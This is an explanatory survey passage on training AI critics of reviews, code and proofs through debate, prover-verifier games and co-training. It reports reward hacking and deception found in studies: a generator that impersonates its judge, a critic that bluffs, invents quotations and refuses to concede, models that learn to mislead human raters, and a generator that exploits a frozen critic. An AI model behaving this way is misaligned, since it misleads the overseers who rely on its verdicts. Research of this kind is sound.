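Some claims in a review or a paper can be checked without judging the whole argument. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic that searches an index of 593,092 computer science papers while it writes a review. Part of the reward comes from checking the critic's citations against its search log, which exposes invented references. The search excludes papers that appeared less than 120 days before the submission deadline, so the critic can't use them against the submission. But a genuine citation may not support the complaint it accompanies. The rest of the reward covers the review's structure and its similarity in meaning to human reviews, so it has the same problems as rewarding a critic for matching human reviewers.

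Arithmetic allows stricter checks. Suppose a paper reports an average of 3.48 from 20 people who each gave a whole-number rating. The ratings would have to add up to 69.6, which whole numbers can't do, so a program could reward a critic for reporting the mistake. If the paper's code and data are public, a program could also rerun an analysis and compare the result with the published one.

For a mathematical claim, the critic can supply a counterexample. The Paper Assistant Tool supplied one for a paper on Banach spaces, exposing a gap that invalidated the main theorem. A single pass by the same underlying model had accepted the false claim.

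These checks provide good evidence, but only for the complaints they cover. A critic trained only on them would get no reward for pointing out a confounded experiment or a conclusion that goes beyond the data.

### Which rewards favour noticing the untuned baseline?

The paper with the untuned baseline shows how differently these rewards would treat the same sound complaint.

| Reward | Would it favour the complaint? |
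|---|---|
| Human ratings | Only if noticing the problem brings the critic's rating closer to the reviewers' average |
| Sentence types and word overlap | Yes, but it would favour a false complaint in similar words just as much |
| Admitted errors | Probably not, because authors rarely retract or correct a paper for this |
| Planted errors | Yes, if trainers planted this kind of flaw |
| Checklist or rubric | Yes, if the reference includes the complaint |
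| Judges of soundness and substantiveness | Yes, if they recognise that tuning could explain the gap |
| Citation check | No |
| Rerunning the baseline | Yes, if tuning closes much of the gap |

Rewarding a critic for matching human ratings could even discourage the complaint. If the reviewers overlooked the appendix and gave the paper an average of 7, a critic that found the problem and gave the paper a 5 would get less reward than one that missed it and gave a 7. Su and colleagues remove appendices before their critic reads a paper, so it could not find the problem.

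An untuned baseline is a fairly easy flaw to plant. Trainers could take a paper that tuned its own method and the baseline equally, and change the text to say that the baseline used default settings. A rubric based on authors' replies might also cover this flaw, since authors can respond by tuning the baseline and reporting the new result.

Rerunning the baseline with 50 settings gives the most direct evidence. This takes a lot of compute, but trainers can use one rerun to judge every critique of the paper. If the tuned baseline reaches 83.8%, the complaint was right and important. If it stays at 81%, the paper's conclusion holds, but the critic was still right that the original comparison didn't support it. A reward based only on the rerun would count this sound criticism as a false alarm. To avoid this, trainers would need to reward the critic for identifying missing evidence, regardless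 of the rerun's result.

A philosophical argument has no baseline to rerun, and philosophers seldom retract an argument because someone has refuted it. Trainers can still plant a fallacy or compare a critique with known objections, but for a new objection they have to rely on a human or model judge.

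## Can a judge's accuracy serve as the critic's reward?

When no test or answer key can confirm a complaint, a person or a model has to judge it. One proposal measures a critique by its effect on this judge. A critique is good if a judge who reads it reaches the truth more often:

value = P(judge is right, with the critique) − P(judge is right, without it)

Suppose a judge rejects the faulty `n_lists` function 40% of the time after seeing only the code, and 90% of the time after also reading a critique that points out the shared list. The critique's reward is then 0.5, the increase in the judge's accuracy. A complaint about the function's name would get little reward, because it gives the judge no reason to change the verdict.

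### Paying for the truth or for winning

Trainers can compute the judge's accuracy, and so use it as a reward, only when they know whether the answer is right. They can avoid this requirement by rewarding the critic for persuading the judge. In a debate, for example, one model defends an answer, the critic attacks it, and the critic gets a reward if the judge rejects the answer.

| Answer | Judge's verdict after the critique | Reward for the judge's accuracy | Reward for winning |
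|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Rejects | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Approves | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Approves | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Rejects | 0 | 1 |

Rewarding a critic for the judge's accuracy and rewarding it for winning the debate agree when the answer is wrong but are opposite when it is right, because the critic can then win only by misleading the judge. Neither reward depends on whether the flaw the critic describes exists, and the same is true of a reward for correct verdicts.

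Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the accuracy reward on maths problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained only the critic, keeping the generator fixed. When they rewarded the critic for the accuracy of its own verdict, it learned to classify solutions reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading a weaker model, the judge, to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

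### Why might debate favour the truth?

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method in 2018. Two copies of a model argue before a judge and receive opposed rewards, so each gains by exposing the other's false claims. If the critic claims that `n_lists` crashes when n is zero, the defender can reply that `[[]] * 0` is an empty list. The judge might not have thought of this but can easily check it.

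This works only if the defender can reply, find what is wrong with the claim, and make the judge understand it. As Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) write in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, models have to get better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them. The critic also needs to know something the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which involved no training, debate raised the judge's macro F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers.

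The main theoretical objection is that some false arguments are harder to refute than to make. Beth Barnes described such "obfuscated arguments" in 2020. If a false proof has a hundred plausible steps, for example, the opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say which step fails. The judge can't reject every argument that is too long to check, because some are sound.

In response, theorists Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed new debate protocols meant to keep the honest side's work manageable. In one of these, called prover–estimator debate, a model breaks its claim into smaller ones, and its opponent estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. The theoretical guarantees depend on assumptions about the arguments and the players. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models under this protocol on long reading tasks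 with checkable answers. They report that incentives can be misaligned even when the rewards carefully follow the theory.

### Debaters trained by self-play

Arnesen, Rein and Michael were the first to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. Two copies of Llama 3 8B each defended one answer to a multiple-choice question about a short story. Both could read the story, while the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. The model first imitated existing debates, then learned from pairs of its own speeches through a version of DPO. A speech's reward was the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debate, so this stage needed no answer key.

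On 433 test questions, training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. For comparison, the researchers also trained a single adviser, or "consultant", that argued without an opponent for an assigned answer, which was right half the time. After training, the consultant persuaded the judge 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

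The researchers also showed the judge two consultants, one for each answer, which helps to explain why debate did better.

| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, assessed separately | 72% |
| Two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the first and last rows come from letting the judge hear both sides, even when neither side sees the other's argument. The judge was also just as accurate after one-round debates, in which nobody could reply. The experiment is therefore good evidence that opposing advocates help a judge, but weak evidence that critique does.

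Having an opponent during training seemed to improve the arguments. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training. Consultants quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated their first. The debaters' win rates also carried over to an untrained GPT-4o judge much better than the consultants' did (correlations of 0.98 and 0.51), so the consultants had apparently learned some of their own judge's quirks.

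### A critic against a generator

Kenton and colleagues tested a form of debate closer to a critic's usual job. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family learned both to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward for the solution was the share of votes that the answer was right, and the reward for the critique was the share that it was wrong. The researchers used known answers only to measure the results.

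Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy held up after its peak. That matters when trainers have no answer key to help them decide when to stop. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a generator rewarded for matching the known answers. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty.

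The critic did not become more truthful. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. This happened because the critic gets 0 if it concedes and all eight votes stay with the generator, but 0.125 if a nitpick wins one vote. Some of its critiques pointed out steps that the generator had skipped. Others quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers.

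A weaker judge made this worse. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited it to fewer than 50 words, the critic bluffed, made up quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the question. Letting the generator reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, and the generator was nearly as accurate as it was with the normal judge. This supports the idea that false claims can be rebutted, although the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

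The researchers also told a generator to answer wrongly, but it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. A critic told to mislead the weak judge kept inventing flaws throughout training. A debate can thus reward a generator for being right without rewarding its critic for being truthful. Kenton and colleagues mention a similar result from a concurrent experiment, in which the generator's accuracy rose while the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques.

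In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave little room to explain a subtle error. This strengthens the objection about how much effort refutations take, at least when a critic's point is true but complicated.

People may also respond to debate differently from the model judges in these experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference between people and weaker models, so a critic's effect on a weak model may poorly predict its effect on a person.

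### Making answers easy to check

Trainers can also train the judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school maths problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was right. A larger one, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it had to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it had to write wrong ones that did. The reward was:

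reward = s × v if v is above 0, and −1 otherwise

Here v is the verifier's score minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role. The sign s is 1 if the solution fits the role and −1 if it doesn't. A wrong solution with a v of 2 earns 2 in the sneaky role and −2 in the helpful one. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, so tricks that had worked became less effective.

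They compared this with rewarding the prover only for right answers. That produced the most accurate prover, but its solutions became harder to follow, and contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged them less accurately. Contractors judged the helpful solutions from prover–verifier training about as well as the starting model's solutions, and the prover solved many more problems than the starting model. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for right answers, a loss the paper calls a "legibility tax". Contractors also got worse at judging the sneaky solutions over successive rounds, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

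The training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It was unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust in later rounds.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by splitting the prover's job between two models. One solves the problem, and the other learns to translate the solution into a form that is easier to check. The translations looked more legible and the system's accuracy did not drop, but the paper leaves testing with human readers to future work.

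Neither paper trains a critic. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky prover could plant flaws for critics to find. Trainers could apply the same game to critiques. A helpful critic would name real flaws, a sneaky critic would invent convincing ones, and the verifier would learn to tell the real flaws from the invented ones. Trainers would first need answers whose flaws they already know.

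### Persuasion without accuracy

A judge's approval can rise without any gain in accuracy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence. The researchers trained models on rewards meant to imitate human approval, then asked people to judge the answers within 3 minutes for reading questions and 10 minutes for programs. Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely changed. The last column shows how often people approved wrong answers before and after training.

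| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of human judgements on this task | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, model of general human preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest unit tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

These figures are now in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports major bugs in the training set-up that made it unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. It also corrects one of the experiments and finds no support for the original claims. It disputes only that the original paper shows models misleading people in ordinary training, not that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to do so.

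Other experiments point the same way as Wen and colleagues' claim:

- *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on feedback raised the share of top ratings to over 80%. On political questions, it also increased weasel words by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%.
- In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence, and it lowered accuracy substantially.
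- *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding models only for changing beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. Guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that also covered how the model persuades improved both its conduct and its persuasiveness.

None of these experiments trained critics, but a critic rewarded for high ratings has the same incentive. The result on facts and evidence is especially relevant because a critique that cites line numbers and specific failures looks as if its writer has checked it. CriticGPT's raters had some protection because they knew about a planted bug, but they could still believe a false claim about the rest of the code. Trainers could adapt Wen and colleagues' measurement by showing raters critiques that the critic wrote before and after training and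 that contain flaws known to be invented. If raters accept a larger share of the invented flaws in the later critiques, the critic has learned to persuade them of falsehoods.

### Does truthfulness carry over to questions without answers?

Trainers could reward a critic for the judge's accuracy on maths and code, then use it on research or philosophy. Whether this works depends on how the critic generalises. In maths, it might learn to point out real flaws clearly, or it might learn which phrases make a judge accept a verdict that happens to be right. Both habits earn the reward, but only the first is useful when nobody knows the right verdict.

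Kirchner and colleagues trained on one kind of problem and did not test other subjects, but they expect that training on varied subjects with known answers could help. Kenton and colleagues call transfer to such tasks the most critical open question about debate. They warn that in these tasks a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible rhetoric.

In a side experiment, they trained on only a fifth of the data. Gains in solving problems then carried over less well to new problems, while gains in convincing the judge declined much less. They suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If that holds across subjects, a critic's ways of persuading the judge could transfer better than its ability to assess answers.

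*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It evolved debating strategies, selecting some for persuading a judge and others for leading to the right answer. The strategies selected for persuasion lost less accuracy on unseen questions in 83% of the conditions tested, and their accuracy on those questions often matched or beat that of the others. This advantage was most consistent in the smallest model. New questions are also a milder test than a new subject. CriticGPT's ability to find flaws carried over from code to other kinds of answers, but that doesn't show that its critiques of those answers were truthful.

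Continuing to train the critic in the new subject is also risky. Without known answers, the reward has to come from approval or winning, and Kenton and colleagues' critic stopped conceding under such a reward despite instructions to be honest. Mixing in maths problems with known answers would preserve some incentive to be truthful. But a critic can easily distinguish a maths problem from a philosophical argument, so it could learn to be truthful only about maths and merely persuasive about philosophy. To detect this, trainers would need to hold out of training some cases in the new subject whose flaws experts have already established.

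## Should the critic and the generator be trained together?

Trainers have to decide whether the generator should change while the critic learns. CTRL and most other pipelines that reward revisions keep the generator fixed. The alternatives are to update both models during training, or to train one model that answers questions and criticises its own answers, as Saunders and colleagues did. A fixed generator makes results easier to interpret, because any improvement in the revisions must come from the critic. But developers keep improving their generators, and a critic trained on one version's mistakes may be poorly prepared for the next version's.

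### How a critic goes stale

Suppose a critic learns from the code of a generator that often writes `[[]] * n`. Further training teaches the generator to build separate lists, and its remaining mistakes are subtler, such as a function that works but is too slow for long lists. The critic has had little practice finding these mistakes, and it may keep warning about shared lists in code that has none.

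Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, looked for this kind of shift in agents that shop online, do simulated household tasks, run simulated science experiments or search for answers. They ran versions of Qwen3-4B from early, middle and late in training on the same test tasks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose each failure. The most common diagnoses changed as training went on, especially in shopping and search.

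### A larger reward near the ceiling

Their method, ECHO, updates the agent and a separate critic together:

1. The agent attempts a task, and the task's official scoring gives the attempt a score s₀ between 0 and 1.
2. The critic reads the attempt and its score, then writes eight critiques.
3. The agent tries again once with each critique, and each new attempt gets a score s₁.
4. GRPO updates the agent using the new scores and the critic using the gain from s₀ to s₁.

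The simplest measure of gain is s₁ − s₀, but it treats a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 like one from 0.90 to 0.95, which is usually harder to achieve. Li and colleagues therefore give each small improvement a weight of 1 / (1 − s + η), which grows as the score s approaches 1. The smoothing term η keeps the weight finite. Adding up the weights between the two scores gives the critic's reward:

gain = ∫ ds / (1 − s + η), from s₀ to s₁ = ln[(1 − s₀ + η) / (1 − s₁ + η)]

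With η at 0.05, a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 gives a reward of ln(0.15/0.10), or about 0.41, while a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 gives ln(0.95/0.90), or about 0.05. The experiments used an η of 0.1, which makes these rewards about 0.29 and 0.05. The penalty for a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 equals the reward for the opposite rise.

However, GRPO removes part of this effect, because all eight critiques concern the same first attempt and only the differences between their rewards count. The logarithm still matters within a group because it stretches the differences between high scores. If three critiques lead to scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, the plain gain in score gives advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, while the logarithmic gain with η at 0.05 gives −1.11, −0.21 and 1.32. If every attempt scores either 0 or 1, the two rewards give identical advantages.

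Li and colleagues therefore tested the logarithm only on the two tasks with graded scores. Replacing it with the plain difference lowered the 4-billion-parameter agent's score from 90.0 to 86.7 in shopping and from 82.9 to 78.6 in science.

### Does keeping the critic up to date help?

The table compares agents trained without a critic, with a frozen critic, and with a critic that ECHO kept updating. The averages for the frozen critic are calculated from the other columns.

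| Agent and critic | Shopping | Household | Science | Search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, frozen | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, updated | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no critic | 83.6 | 89.5 | 81.2 | 42.3 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, frozen | 85.0 | 92.5 | 72.2 | 42.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, updated | 90.0 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 46.8 | 79.0 |

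Updating the critic helped on every task, and training took only 11% to 25% longer than without a critic. The frozen critic was slightly worse on average than having no critic, but only because of a large drop in science. Staleness may not explain the gap between the updated and frozen critics, because the frozen one seems to have had no critic training. The comparison may mainly show that training a critic helps. Freezing a trained critic halfway through would be a better test of staleness.

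The updated critic changed along with the agent. By Gemini 2.5 Pro's classification, the share of shopping critiques that gave only general guidance fell from 62% to 9% during training, while the share that pinpointed an error rose from 13% to 42%. Like Retroformer's critic, this one had an easier job because it saw the score of each attempt.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* tested joint training on writing, where there is no official score. Training the critic once and then the generator raised the generator's WritingBench score from 72.33 to 75.96. Alternating between them for three rounds, with the same total amount of data, raised it to 76.72. Human raters preferred the three-round version's texts for 36 of 49 prompts and the single-round version's for 5. But the alternating generator also learned from its own newer texts, so some of the gain might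 have occurred even if the critic had stayed the same.

The paper also shows that a critic trained for one generator can provide most of the same benefit to another. A critic trained for Qwen3-8B raised that generator's score by 3.63 points. Critics trained in the same way for two smaller generators, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, raised Qwen3-8B's score by 2.75 and 2.29 points.

### When the critic also rewards the generator

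In *RL Tango* (2025), a critic marks each step of a maths solution as correct or incorrect. The generator's reward combines these marks with whether the final answer is right. The critic's reward depends on its final verdict and the format of its response. The critic is updated once for every three generator updates.

Most of the generator's early solutions were wrong, so the critic soon learned to reject everything, the same shortcut that unbalanced data encouraged in Arbiter. The researchers fixed this by weighting verdicts on the rarer class more heavily. They applied the weights after GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would otherwise have cancelled them. With the critic's help, the generator averaged 46.1% on five sets of maths problems, compared with 37.0% when trained only on final answers.

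In a smaller experiment, 1.5-billion-parameter models joined the last letters of several words. With a frozen critic, the generator was less accurate than one trained without a critic, because the early step marks were misleading. With a frozen generator, the critic improved at first and then levelled off. This suggests that a critic benefits from seeing new mistakes, although each critic was apparently tested on its own generator's solutions, so the tests differed.

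A generator can also learn to exploit a frozen critic whose scores are its reward. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the critic outputs only a number. During training, the critic's score rose from about 3 to over 80 while the true success rate fell from 78% to 0%. Refitting the critic after every update kept its scores realistic. Refitting requires knowing which answers are right, which is difficult for proofs and harder for essays.

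### Can the models label their own training data?

As a generator of proofs improves, its critic needs newer and harder proofs to practise on, and someone has to score them. Shao and colleagues began with expert scores for DeepSeekMath-V2 and then automated the process:

1. The critic writes n separate analyses of a new proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes m separate judgements. The analysis counts as valid if a majority confirm its findings.
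3. If at least k valid analyses give the proof the lowest score that any analysis gave it, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis finds a confirmed flaw, the proof gets 1, the top score.
5. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues say its labels aligned well with expert judgement, but they give no figures for the agreement or values for n, m and k.

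A made-up example shows why repeated analyses can help. Suppose n is 16 and k is 2. Each analysis has a 20% chance of finding the real flaw in a flawed proof, and a 2% chance of inventing a flaw in a sound proof that the meta-verifier confirms. If the analyses are independent and all confirmed ones give the same score, the results are:

| Proof | Labelled flawed | Labelled sound | Discarded or sent to experts |
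|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Sound | 4% | 72% | 24% |

A critic that usually misses a flaw can thus produce fairly reliable labels. But the analyses come from one model, so they aren't fully independent. If the model never detects a certain kind of gap, all 16 analyses miss it, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next critic learns to accept gaps of that kind.

### What does a generator earn for admitting a flaw?

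Shao and colleagues noticed that when the generator wrote and assessed a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate critic easily found flaws. They therefore trained it to follow each proof with an honest analysis. If the response has the right format, the reward is:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |claimed score − proof score|) × meta-verification score

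The critic provides the proof score, and the meta-verification score measures whether the self-analysis is sound. The table assumes that both are accurate.

| Proof score | Generator's analysis of its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims a score of 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Claims a score of 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | Claims a score of 0 and names the real flaw | 0.24 |
| 0 | Claims a score of 0 because of an invented flaw | 0 |
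| 0 | Claims a score of 1 | 0 |

The generator receives a reward of 0.24 for admitting that its proof is flawed, and nothing for claiming that the flawed proof is correct. Repairing the proof earns a much larger reward, which also encourages the generator to look for flaws before it finishes.

The generator still has some incentive to overclaim, because it has to name the flaw when it reports one. Suppose it estimates that its finished proof has a 40% chance of being right, and that it has a 50% chance of naming the flaw if the proof is wrong. Claiming a score of 1 then earns an average of 0.24 × 0.4, or about 0.10, for the analysis. Reporting a flaw earns an average of 0.24 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.07, so the generator does better by calling the proof correct even though it is probably wrong.

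The trained model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to experts who checked its proofs. On problems it couldn't fully solve, it typically identified the real issues in its own proofs. This is good evidence that one model can learn both to write proofs and to critique them well. However, these results came from a search that began with 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, and the paper doesn't compare them with results from separately trained models.

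### Critique between the steps

*Stepwise Think-Critique* combines the two jobs even more closely. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model writes one step of a maths solution, then a short critique of that step with a score of 0 or 1, and then the next step. It first learns this format from 5,056 solutions with critiques by GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, the critique reward depends on whether the model's last score matches whether its final answer is correct, and this reward changes only how the model writes critiques. In the last stage, training switches every 40 updates between rewarding answers and rewarding critiques, to reduce conflict between the two goals.

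The model was at first very lenient in judging its final answers, as it was in judging single steps. After fine-tuning, it approved 98.8% of its right answers but rejected only 11.4% of its wrong ones. Reinforcement learning without the critique reward raised the rejection rate for wrong answers to 21.2%. Adding the critique reward raised it to 42.6%, while approval of right answers fell to 89.8%. These rates exclude responses without a readable final score, which were nearly half of all responses after fine-tuning and about a fifth after full training.

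Problem-solving improved too. The share of problems the model solved in one attempt fell from 41.2% to 39.1% after fine-tuning, then rose to 48.4% after reinforcement learning. But the trained model did just as well (48.5%) when told to leave out the critiques, so writing them didn't help it solve problems. Using its step scores as an additional reward for solving problems produced no robust gain either.

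### Shared knowledge or shared blind spots?

The main argument for a single model is that solving a problem and checking a solution require much of the same knowledge. In support of this, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for checking its own answers made it about as good at solving problems as ordinary training did. Similarly, Meng and colleagues' model wrote better first drafts of web pages when training also rewarded its verdicts.

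A critic that shares the generator's knowledge can also share its errors. In one solution, the *Stepwise Think-Critique* model converted 3 megaparsecs to 3,000 parsecs instead of 3 million, and its critique approved the step. A model that has learned the wrong conversion will probably use it again when it checks the work. Rahman and colleagues' experiment with majority votes showed that repeating the check may not help.

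There is less evidence that models favour their own work. The leniency in DeepSeekMath-V2 and *Stepwise Think-Critique* appeared before either model had received a reward for judging itself, so it may have come from a lack of skill. To test for favouritism, researchers would need to give a model its own answers and another model's, with equally obvious flaws, and compare how many it misses in each.

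A separate critic can also get fresh data by training on answers from each new version of the generator, much as Saunders and colleagues collected critiques in rounds. Starting the critic from a different base model might also reduce the errors it shares with the generator, although none of these experiments tests that. A single model is simpler to run and may learn more from the same data, but it needs outside checks more. In a loop like DeepSeekMath-V2's, experts should also score some of the proofs that every analysis approved. Flaws the model can't detect would be in those proofs, and the automatic process sends people only the proofs on which its analyses disagree.
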